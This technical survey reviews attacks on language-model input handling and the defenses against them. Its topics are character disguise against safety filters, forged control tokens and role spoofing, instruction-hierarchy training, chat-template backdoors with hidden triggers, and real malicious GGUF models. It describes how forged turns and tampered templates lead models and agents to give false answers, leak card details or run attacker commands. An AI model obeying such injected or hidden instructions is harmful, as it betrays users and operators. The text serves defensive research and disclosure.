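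There is some evidence that normalization helps safety filters as well. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a Polish filter that checks for five categories, including hate and self-harm. They disguised 520 prompts in six ways and counted how many of the category verdicts changed. Normalization reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.7% to 3.0% overall, and from 5.5% to zero for look-alike characters. They acknowledge that the test is partly circular, since they were undoing changes they had made themselves. An attacker who knew the normalization rules could look for changes that the rules miss.

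The harm from normalizing text falls heavily on languages other than English. A table that replaces Cyrillic letters one by one with Latin lookalikes would turn the Russian word "она" ("she") into a mix of Latin and Cyrillic, which is what the table is supposed to remove. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a pipeline that also strips accents. In Spanish, this would change "año" ("year") to "ano" ("anus"), which a filter for sexual content might flag. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing Polish accents, because the filter already coped without them and stripping them had lost information. *Reverse CAPTCHA* warns that removing every zero-width character can break Indic scripts and emoji made of several joined characters, and recommends removing only the specific patterns that attackers use.

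Heavier rewriting can also change how a filter judges ordinary text that nobody has disguised. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) converted 18,373 informal English, Korean and Vietnamese sentences to standard form. OpenAI's moderation model changed its verdict on 385 of them, or 2.1%. The share it flagged rose from 7.0% to 7.6% overall and from 3.7% to 4.4% in Vietnamese. Some of the new verdicts may be corrections and others new mistakes.

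A service can limit the damage by replacing look-alikes only in the copy that goes to the filter, so that the model still gets what the user wrote. But if the service strips invisible characters only from the filter's copy, an instruction hidden in them reaches the model but not the filter. The service should therefore remove suspicious invisible characters from both copies or reject the request.

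A defense could also flag strange text without changing it. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defense for automated hiring, flags invisible characters, as well as words that mix Latin letters with letters from another alphabet. Its risk score prevents many weak signals from adding up to the highest rating, because wrongly flagging a real applicant is also harmful.

Normalizing text adds little computing time. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested systems that fetch web pages and found that Unicode normalization added less than 0.5% to the response time. A fuller cleaning of the pages added 3.1%, and the two together lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Developers do need to be careful about which text they normalize. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that cleaning text helps when the classifier is in use, but cleaning its training data removes the disguised examples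 it could have learned from.

### Changing the filter's tokens

Normalization doesn't stop TokenBreak, because the attack uses ordinary letters. Evans and colleagues recommend choosing a filter with a Unigram tokenizer. A trained model depends on its own vocabulary, so switching tokenizers usually means replacing the whole filter, then setting new thresholds and repeating the tests. Results from Hackett and colleagues show that the new filter would still need protection from invisible and look-alike characters. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* combines a DeBERTa model with tokenization that Meta revised to resist fragmented tokens and tricks with spaces.

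Checking for the fragmentation itself takes less computation. *Broken-Token* (2025) calculates the average number of characters per token and flags text that breaks into unusually many short pieces. The tokenizer has to run anyway, so the check adds almost no work. But tokenizers also break up ordinary text in many languages other than English. A single threshold would flag some people simply for writing in their own language, so a service would have to set a separate one for each language.

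Giving the filter and the model the same token numbers would remove the mismatch in how they split text. Doing this matters most for services that accept token numbers directly, because the filter's own tokenizer might split the text differently.

The drawback is that the filter has to share the model's vocabulary, so a company with several models may need several filters. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes why a safety method based on one model's tokens is hard to move to another model. One token can become several in the new vocabulary, and two tokens, such as "danger" and "dangerous", can become the same one. The paper's solution maps the tokens once for each new model and adjusts their weights so that none is counted twice, which takes little computing time.

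A filter and a model can interpret text differently even when they receive identical tokens. A small filter may miss the meaning of fragments that a large model can interpret, and the large model itself refuses less reliably when text is split in unusual ways. The filter would also need disguised examples in its training data.

### Checking the reply

A filter on the reply doesn't have to decipher the request. The model will often answer in normal spelling even when the request looked strange, which makes a harmful answer easier to recognize. Hackett and colleagues describe a basic filter system as one that checks both prompts and replies, but their experiments tested only the detection of prompts.

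The second check requires another run of the filter for every reply. If the service shows answers word by word, it must either hold text back until the filter has checked it or withdraw text the user has already read. An agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file before the filter checks its final reply, so the service would have to check each action before carrying it out.

Inserted characters can also disguise a harmful reply. *Emoji Attack* (2024) found that they often made models that judge replies less likely to recognize harmful ones, so a service should normalize its copy of the reply before the filter checks it.

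## Can text in a message pass for part of the conversation's structure?

A web page can contain the characters that developers use to write a turn marker. The tokenizers of many open-weight models convert those characters into the marker itself, so the model can receive text from the page as if it were a new user request or a system instruction.

### One encoder for two kinds of text

Most control tokens have a written form as well as a number, so that programmers can use them in a chat template. The template joins these written forms and the messages into one string. Before the tokenizer splits the ordinary text, it searches the string for every entry in a table of added tokens and replaces each match with that token's reserved number. The tokenizer has no record of which characters came from the template and which from a message.

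In the invented numbering used earlier, 1 opens the user's turn, 2 closes it and 3 opens the assistant's. Suppose a user pastes in part of a programming tutorial that happens to include the written form of the closing marker. The model might receive:

1, 512, 88, 2, 640, 71, 2, 3

The first 2 came from the tutorial and the second from the template, but the numbers are identical, so the user's turn seems to end halfway through. In control-token forgery, an attacker does this on purpose and then opens a turn of their own. The attacker needs no inside knowledge, because open-weight models are published with their markers and templates. The attack also works on templates that nobody has tampered with.

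Willison's *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (2024) relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that prompt injection resists this solution because natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. That is true of injected instructions in general, but control tokens are a short, fixed list of numbers that a server can keep out of messages.

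Yang and colleagues state the condition for doing so. Let C be the set of reserved numbers that the template uses, and E(t) the token numbers that the encoder produces from a text t. The system is safe from forgery if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker could choose.

In other words, no message may encode to a control token. A standard tokenizer fails this requirement even for the simplest t, the written form of a control token. Forgery can also do damage without influencing the model's answer. Ding (2025) showed in the slides *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens* that control tokens in user prompts could crash entire serving engines.

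### An audit of 256 tokenizers

To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load without running the model's own code. They ran sample conversations through the templates of the remaining 256 to see which control tokens each used, then put the written forms of those tokens into user messages.

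All 256 tokenizers produced control tokens from message text. In 99.6% of cases, this also happened when the text went through the function that serving software calls to apply the chat template. Willison had expected that function to handle the problem but wanted confirmation.

Forgery still worked on 56.6% of the tokenizers with the usually recommended defense, a setting in Hugging Face's software that makes the tokenizer split special tokens into ordinary pieces. The setting applies only to tokens that a model's files register as special, and 56.2% of the models had at least one unregistered control token. These were most often the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. The setting protected all 16 models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but 84.7% of Qwen's 59 models and 72.2% of DeepSeek's 18 remained vulnerable.

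Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, independently found the same gap. In 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which covered 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models, the setting left tool markers untouched. Forgeries made only of these markers succeeded 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points more often when the tokenizer encoded them as control tokens rather than ordinary tokens. Agents read web pages and emails through tool results, so the setting is weakest where most text from strangers comes in.

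### Control tokens with no written form

A more thorough repair is to make sure no text can produce a control token. Mistral's documentation page *Control Tokens* describes tokens that exist only as numbers, with written forms shown just for human readers. But the software that loads a model has to implement this design. Yang and colleagues used a standard tokenizer to forge turns on models including Mistral's Ministral 3 8B.

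Their defense, nameless tokenization, applies the idea to existing models without retraining. It copies the tokenizer and empties the copy's table of added tokens. The copy splits ordinary text as before but cannot turn any string into a control token. The defense then runs the chat template with a placeholder for each message, cuts the result at the template's markers, and inserts the token numbers for those markers directly. All the remaining text, including the messages, goes through the copied tokenizer.

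A string filter instead compares each message with a list of forbidden strings, so it protects the model only if the list is complete and no later step turns some other string into a forbidden one. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 variations on the written forms, with changes to case, spacing and Unicode encoding. Without a defense, 27.3% produced a control token, and with the usual setting 5.1% did. Filters that listed the written forms stopped all of them, as did nameless tokenization. The result for nameless tokenization would hold for any string because of how the encoder is built, while the filters' result covers only the strings tested.

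The guarantee depends on control tokens being reachable only through the table. Zhan and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, keeps five of its tool markers in the main vocabulary, where emptying the table wouldn't remove them. For such models they built an encoder that rules out any split containing a reserved token and takes the shortest split that remains. They also warn against calling the splitting algorithm directly, which seems to work on the markers a programmer would test but drops leading spaces and deletes emoji.

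Nameless tokenization can also clash with re-tokenizing, the repair for unusual splits. A control token and the ordinary tokens that spell its name decode to the same text, so a server that converts a finished prompt to text and tokenizes it again will turn every forged marker into a real control token. The server should instead re-tokenize each message separately, with the encoder that can't produce control tokens.

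### The cost to legitimate text

Some people have good reasons to send a model text that contains its own markers. A programmer might want help with a log of past conversations or a guide to chat templates. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 test items, each containing a block of text with the model's markers. The model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or replace them all with a given word. They compared nameless tokenization with three sanitizers, which delete the markers, replace them with a placeholder or swap in look-alike characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models.

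| Treatment of markers in messages | Copy | Name first | Count | Replace | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Delete | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Placeholder | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Standard tokenization does badly because a model copying a marker may produce the control token that ends its own turn. The sanitizers fail at copying because the original text never reaches the model. Placeholders and look-alike characters do somewhat better than nameless tokenization at replacing markers, a task that doesn't require the original text.

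On prompts without markers, nameless tokenization always produced the same token sequences as the standard tokenizer. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9% with nameless tokenization and 89.1% with the standard tokenizer, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation in one model. The 200 items are artificial, so they don't measure how often real users would run into the sanitizers' errors. But even if those errors are rare, there is little reason to accept them when an encoder can avoid them.

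### What forged turns can do without the token

Keeping control tokens out of messages turns out to stop fewer attacks than one might expect. Yang and colleagues hid a harmless instruction, to reply with a fixed code, in the text of 296 simple tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The wording of the instruction stayed the same and only the marker in front of it changed. The system message described the task and nothing else. These are the average attack success rates, in percent:

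| Marker before the instruction | Standard | Delete | Placeholder | Look-alike | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled user turn | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

Removing the control token lowered the success rate of forged user turns only from 99.9% to 92.8%, which is about the rate for a misspelled marker. So most of the effect came from text that looks like a turn boundary, and the control token added only about seven points. With a differently worded instruction, removing the token didn't help (90.8% before and 92.0% after). Deleting the markers worked better because it also removed the text that looks like a turn boundary.

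Forged system turns succeeded more often once the control tokens were gone. The increase came from three of the five models, above all Llama 3.1 8B, where the success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that the marker text is now part of the current user turn. With real control tokens, the instruction is in a separate system turn followed by a new user turn, and some models may have answered that later turn instead. The sanitizers also raised the average success rate, so the effect isn't specific to nameless tokenization.

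The drop in the success rate of forged tool results, from 33.1% to 7.4%, is the best result in the table, but it comes almost entirely from one model. Only two of the five models have a tool role in their templates, and the attack hardly ever worked on one of them, Ministral. On the other, Qwen3.8-27B, the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%.

### When the system message warns the model

The control token mattered far more after Yang and colleagues told the model in the system message to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. On Llama 3.1 8B, this warning cut the success rate of unmarked instructions from 63.5% to 4.1%, but forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Nameless tokenization lowered that to 50.0%. On Ministral 3 8B, the warning stopped every unmarked instruction, but forged turns succeeded 99.0% of the time with the control token and 23.3% without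 it.

Models often follow an injected instruction that has no marker at all if the prompt lacks the warning, so the token adds little. Once the warning is included, the attacker has to make the instruction seem to come from outside the data, and a real turn boundary does that much better than text resembling one. The effect varies between models. Gemma 4 31B resisted nearly all the injected instructions when warned, while gpt-oss-20b ignored the warning altogether.

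Results from agents support this explanation. Zhan and colleagues placed forged system turns in tool results and counted how often the agent then called the attacker's tool. They tested the same text with its markers encoded as control tokens and with the markers split into ordinary tokens, and checked that the extra tokens alone made almost no difference. On attacks meant to cause direct harm, splitting the markers lowered the success rate from 98.2% to 39.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 71.5% to 11.1% on GLM-4.5 and from 85.0% to 26.2% on Seed-OSS 36B. A model has less reason to obey a tool result than a user, so a convincing boundary helps the attacker a lot here too.

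Qwen3 8B was the exception, as the attack success rate fell only from 84.8% to 75.3%. This model writes out its reasoning before acting, and it seems to have inferred from the text alone that a new turn had begun. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the success rate for split markers fell to 35.8%, while attacks with real control tokens became slightly more successful.

They traced the token's influence to its embedding. On Llama 3.1, the attack was just as strong when they replaced that embedding with the most similar ordinary token's. An attacker can therefore use ordinary tokens that resemble the reserved ones. When Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried many alternative markers against the defense, success rose back to between 70.4% and 92.2% on the four models, within about 12 points of the undefended rate. None of those markers contained a control token,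 so they all met the safe condition.

### Text that only sounds like another speaker

Hosted models have the same weakness, even where the provider keeps control tokens out of messages. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put requests in tool results behind imitation markers made of ordinary tokens. They first measured how often each model carried out a malicious task when the real user asked for it, since a model may refuse such a task whoever asks. GPT-5.4 complied with the user 49.8% of the time and with the imitation 47.8%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%. With harmless tasks, the imitation succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The tests allowed any characters in a tool result, so a service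 that alters suspicious characters might do better.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggest in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this happens because the style of a text can apparently override its role markers. They trained linear classifiers on a model's internal state, using identical web text placed in different roles so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they put a whole conversation with gpt-oss-20b inside the user's turn. The classifier gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. The probability of being reasoning was also 85% when the passages had the correct markers.

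This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model registered the injected text least strongly as the user's to 70% when it did so most strongly. So even if a server blocks every forged control token, the model still needs to be able to tell who is speaking.

### Training models to rank their instructions

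Structured queries combine a change to the input with a change to the weights. In *StruQ* (2024), reserved tokens separate the instructions from the data, and a filter deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developers then train the model on examples with instructions in both parts, teaching it to follow only those in the instruction part. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) objects that this requires a new interface and retraining, which a company building on someone else's hosted model may be unable to do. The filter also causes the harm to legitimate text that Yang and colleagues measured.

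Other methods build the separation into the embeddings. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of one model. In the version with ordinary training, forged system turns succeeded 98.0% of the time with the standard tokenizer and 66.6% with nameless tokenization. In the ASIDE version, which represents instructions and data differently, no attack they tried succeeded more than 0.3% of the time with either tokenizer, but accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the ordinary model. The third version added a learned signal for the role to each token. In that version, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%. Two good defenses can evidently interfere with each other, so developers have to test the combination they intend to use.

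Large developers mostly rely on the instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and tool results come last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it with sets. B₀ contains all possible replies, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

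If the system message requires an answer in English and the user asks for a single sentence, the model should give one English sentence. If the user instead asks for French, the two instructions conflict, and the model should answer in English.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind. A second model wrote the lower-ranking message and kept revising it to find weaknesses, while a short program checked whether the reply obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers, who could adapt to the model's replies, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. Adding a check on the model's output lowered their success rate to 7.1%. The training also slightly reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat, from 71% to 66%.

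More recent results are better still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of automated attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. These rates are averages per attempt, and attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979⁵⁰⁰).

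Training a model to respect the hierarchy also makes a forged label more useful to an attacker, which gives developers more reason to secure the tokenizer. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that models learn to give more influence to whatever carries a privileged label, so correct labeling becomes a security requirement. Zhan and colleagues saw a related effect in all three pairs of models they compared. The instruction-tuned version favored real control tokens more strongly than its base model did.

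Training against one kind of impersonation may not help with another. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to identify the true source of text that merely sounded like another speaker. The model learned this well, but its accuracy improved on only a few kinds of imitation marker, to 36.2%, and did not improve on Qwen's own format. Training on imitation markers gave no protection against misleading style.

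They suggest a check that doesn't depend on the model getting this right. It compares the server's record of which text came from a tool with the model's internal state. They trained a linear classifier on that state to tell tool output from other text, using artificial conversations made of random tokens. If the classifier labels part of a tool result as other text, the server flags it. The classifier separated clean conversations from successful impersonations almost perfectly, including kinds of impersonation it hadn't been trained on. The check can't detect an injected instruction that doesn't impersonate anyone, and only those running the model's weights can use it.

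## What can a tampered chat template do?

Keeping control tokens out of messages protects a conversation's structure only if the chat template builds that structure correctly. A tampered template can add its own system instruction and surround it with real control tokens, so the model cannot distinguish it from an instruction the operator wrote.

### A program inside the model file

Developers write most chat templates in Jinja2, a small programming language for producing text. A template can loop over messages, test conditions and edit strings, and the serving system runs it on every request. Templates need these features for ordinary purposes, such as listing the tools an agent can use.

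GGUF, a popular format for running models on a personal computer, puts the weights, tokenizer and template in one file. The original developers usually release full-size weights, and other people convert them into smaller GGUF files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

A checksum is a short value calculated from data, which changes if the data change. Replacing the template doesn't change a checksum of the weights alone. It does change a checksum of the whole file, but that only helps someone who knows the correct value. The original developer's checksum can't be used to verify a converted file, because conversion changes the weights too.

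Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, and let p be a hidden system instruction. The tampered template T′ then works like this:

T′(m) = p + T(m) if the latest user message contains a chosen phrase; otherwise T′(m) = T(m).

Security researchers call this a backdoor and the chosen phrase its trigger. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would with the original template, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the phrase. An attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may be hundreds of lines long.

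### Eighteen models with and without the trigger

Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tested such templates on 18 open-weight models from seven families. In the first experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the tampered template, and with or without the trigger. These are some of the results, in percent of answers correct:

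| Model | Original template, no trigger | Tampered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0 | 67.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8 | 4.4 |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6 | 14.8 |

The wrong answers were fluent and confident. Asked for the capital of Australia, Llama 3.1 8B answered Sydney.

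Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models lost more accuracy, probably because they follow instructions more reliably. Fogel and colleagues also found that models that were better at following instructions tended to lose more accuracy, though they say their study doesn't establish the cause. Qwen3 4B was the main exception and still answered two thirds of the questions correctly.

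In the other two conditions, accuracy differed from the baseline by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Most of this difference may come from the wording of the trigger, which also changes the prompt. For the three models with full results, the tampered template without the trigger changed accuracy on llama.cpp by at most 0.2 points, while the trigger with the original template changed it by 1.0 to 2.8 points.

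In a second experiment, the models were instructed to include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, they did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so in the other conditions.

The researchers ran three of the 18 models on all four serving engines in the study: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy with the trigger was between 2.0% and 9.8% in every combination. Switching engines offers little protection because each one gives the model the same altered text.

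### Agents that follow the hidden instruction

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues had a web-browsing agent buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs, the agent sent invented card details to the researchers' server when it reached the checkout, then completed the purchase as usual. In three runs of a task where the agent never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

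Four runs are only a demonstration, but the researchers also tested the attack on AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents. The tampered template got the agent to carry out the attacker's task in 68.9% of cases with gpt-oss-20b, 60.9% with an 8-billion-weight Mistral model and 19.2% with Qwen3 8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In about 46% of the cases where the attack failed with Qwen3, the model reasoned only about the user's task. In 28% it ran out of tokens while reasoning, and in 15% it miscopied an account number, so its lower rate doesn't show that it recognized the attack.

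AgentDojo includes a defense that puts delimiters around outside content so that the model can recognize it as data. This defense made no measurable difference because the hidden instruction was in the system message. In another set of tests, a stronger warning reduced the attack's success rate on the Mistral model from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

A filter that checks the user's message before the template runs can't detect the added instruction either. Training a model to rank the system message above everything else doesn't help, because the attacker's text now has that rank. The model could still refuse an instruction that is harmful in itself, but these models rarely did. They are all fairly small or old, and stronger safety training might make refusals more common.

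### When the model has to look for the trigger

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested a simpler design, in which the template adds the same instruction to every system message and the model itself has to notice the trigger. They had six open-weight models classify texts, such as film reviews or spam, and used the added instruction to tell each model to give a particular label whenever the trigger appeared.

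With a single word as the trigger, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's label 99.6% of the time when choosing between two sentiments, but only 35.6% when choosing among six product categories. Mistral Small dropped from 100% to 16.6% on the same two tasks. Some of the test texts already belonged under the attacker's label, so a model that classified perfectly and ignored the trigger would still give that label 50% of the time with two labels and 16.7% with six. The attack on Mistral Small therefore had no effect on the product task.

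This design is also easier to notice, because the instruction is present even without the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary texts changed little in most cases, but Mistral Small's accuracy at spotting spam fell from 77.3% to 51.8%.

Wang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They couldn't alter these services' templates, so they put the instruction in the system message instead. The instruction succeeded at least 91% of the time on every task. Capable models evidently follow such instructions reliably, but the test doesn't show that an outsider could tamper with a hosted model's template.

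### Hidden instructions and hidden code

Both teams uploaded tampered templates to Hugging Face, and the platform's automated scans raised no warning. The scans check for malware, unsafe ways of loading data and known threats in model files. A template backdoor consists of ordinary text and conditional statements, so it contains none of these.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o whether templates contained malicious instructions. They showed it each of 40 tampered templates five times, and it missed 35 of them every time. It raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do much better, since the task is essentially reading.

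A malicious template may also be able to exploit a conventional software flaw to run its own code on the server. This can happen when Jinja2 runs without a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to the rest of the computer. NIST's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail* describes this flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python. The package's developers fixed it in version 0.2.72.

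SGLang made the same mistake two years later. In April 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that SGLang's function for ranking documents by relevance rendered templates without a sandbox. An attacker who got someone to load a malicious model could take over the server. CERT/CC recommended sandboxed rendering but got no reply from SGLang's maintainers while preparing the warning. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

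Sandboxing fixes this flaw because no legitimate template needs to run programs or read files on the server. But every template has to add text to the prompt, so a sandbox can't block a hidden instruction, and even a fully patched server still runs template backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* suggests testing a template by rendering it in a sandbox and checking for a security error. A template that only adds an instruction would pass this test.

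### From possibility to real abuse

As of January 2026, there was no sign that anyone had used such a template against real users. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* reports a survey in which the software company Splunk collected metadata from about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face. Removing duplicates and other noise left about 1,200 distinct entries, and further comparison left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting.

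Hodgkinson compared the template shown on each model's page with the one inside the file. The differences were stylistic or came from adapting a model to different software. None appeared malicious, and Hodgkinson called the attack "a plausible but currently unexploited risk". The survey could have missed a backdoor if its first filtering steps removed it as noise, but the results suggest that widespread abuse was unlikely at the time.

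By November, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of repositories with GGUF files as 226,310, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious.

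Two of the models had a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely appended after the weights, where serving software doesn't read. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker changed the templates on November 26, a few days after uploading the models. The new templates made the models begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. Earlier downloads contained the program but not the template that used it. The other three models' templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script, with a trigger so common that many users would type it by chance.

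Someone was therefore trying to use tampered templates against real people, but the number of victims is unknown. A download doesn't show that anyone ran the model, and the attack also needed a person or an agent to carry out the command. Düzgün counts downloads as victims in the report's title, which this evidence doesn't support.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. A file identical to one of them was still available from Ollama's library, where the page showed 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people already have.

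### Checking where a template came from

The most direct defense is to compare a downloaded template with the one from the model's original developer. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this and shows every line that differs, so an added condition stands out even if the attacker has disguised its purpose.

Comparing templates also turns up many legitimate changes. Companies add their own system messages, and people who convert models fix errors or adapt templates to other software. Fogel and colleagues think the number of false alarms would make comparison impractical across a whole platform. A company with only a few models, though, can have someone read the differences. It can also ignore the template in the file and load a trusted copy separately, which llama.cpp allows.

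A platform could instead scan for suspicious combinations, such as a condition on the user's words followed by a new system instruction. Such a scan would have caught Fogel and colleagues' templates, but they acknowledge that an attacker who expected it could disguise the pattern.

Nameless tokenization, the defense against forged control tokens, might incidentally block tampered templates that activate only when the user's message contains a trigger. The template runs on placeholders instead of the user's words, so its check for the trigger would never succeed. The defense wouldn't stop a template that adds its instruction every time, as in *BadTemplate*.

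Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, argues that developers should cryptographically sign their templates. A signature lets users check who released a template and whether anyone has changed it since. Signing the whole package would be better, because the signature would also cover the tokenizer, the default settings and any extra data after the weights.

The original developer's signature no longer matches a file after conversion, so either the developer has to publish signed conversions or users have to trust whoever converted the file. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer had good intentions. The November attacker could have signed the malicious models with their own key, and the signatures would have been valid. Users therefore also need a list of signers they trust. They should stay on the version they checked until they have checked the next one,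 because the two models with the Windows program became active through a later update.

### What the platforms replied

Pillar Security had reported the problem well before the November attacks. Fogel (2025) explains in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that Hugging Face's page showed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a tampered one in the others, which would mislead even a user who checked the page.

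Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a matter of how its site displayed templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. The company behind LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and downloading trusted models. LM Studio loaded templates automatically and didn't show them in its model browser, so few users would have known there was anything to review. Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues last revised their paper.

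The platforms are partly right. A custom template isn't a flaw in itself, and no platform can judge the purpose of every instruction. But a platform wouldn't need to judge purpose to show each file's template and mark where it differs from the original developer's.

### Templates that carry safety instructions

Templates are also useful for defense because they run on every request and users can't change their rules through prompts. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's text and label that text as untrusted. They tested one model from each of the seven families on 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless questions.

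The models refused an average of 61% of the jailbreaks without the template or a safety-oriented system message, 67% with the system message alone, 69% with the template alone and 73% with both. They refused almost none of the harmless questions. But the template alone did not help the Mistral model, and adding it to the system message lowered Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate from 73% to 63%.

These templates defend against users but not against someone who replaces the template. If the encoder couldn't produce control tokens from messages, a safety template wouldn't need to remove role markers. It could label the text as untrusted instead, which would avoid the damage that removing them does to legitimate text.

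## How far do sampling settings change a model's safety?

Even with an untampered template and canonical tokenization, a model can answer the same request differently each time, because the software usually draws each token at random. The model therefore refuses a request with a certain probability, and a safety test at one sampling setting measures that probability only at that setting.

### Refusal as a probability

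Suppose a model can open its answer in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to compliance, and the refusal opening has a logit 4 points higher. The softmax formula gives the compliance opening a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4 / T)) at temperature T, which is 0.03% at temperature 0.5, 1.8% at temperature 1 and 11.9% at temperature 2. Greedy decoding never picks it. Top-p at 0.9 also removes it at temperature 1, because the refusal opening has a probability of 98.2%. At temperature 2, the refusal opening's probability falls to 88.1%, below the 90% cutoff, so top-p keeps both openings if the engine applies temperature first.

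With the same weights, a tester using greedy decoding would report that this model always refuses, while a user at another setting might see it comply about one time in eight.

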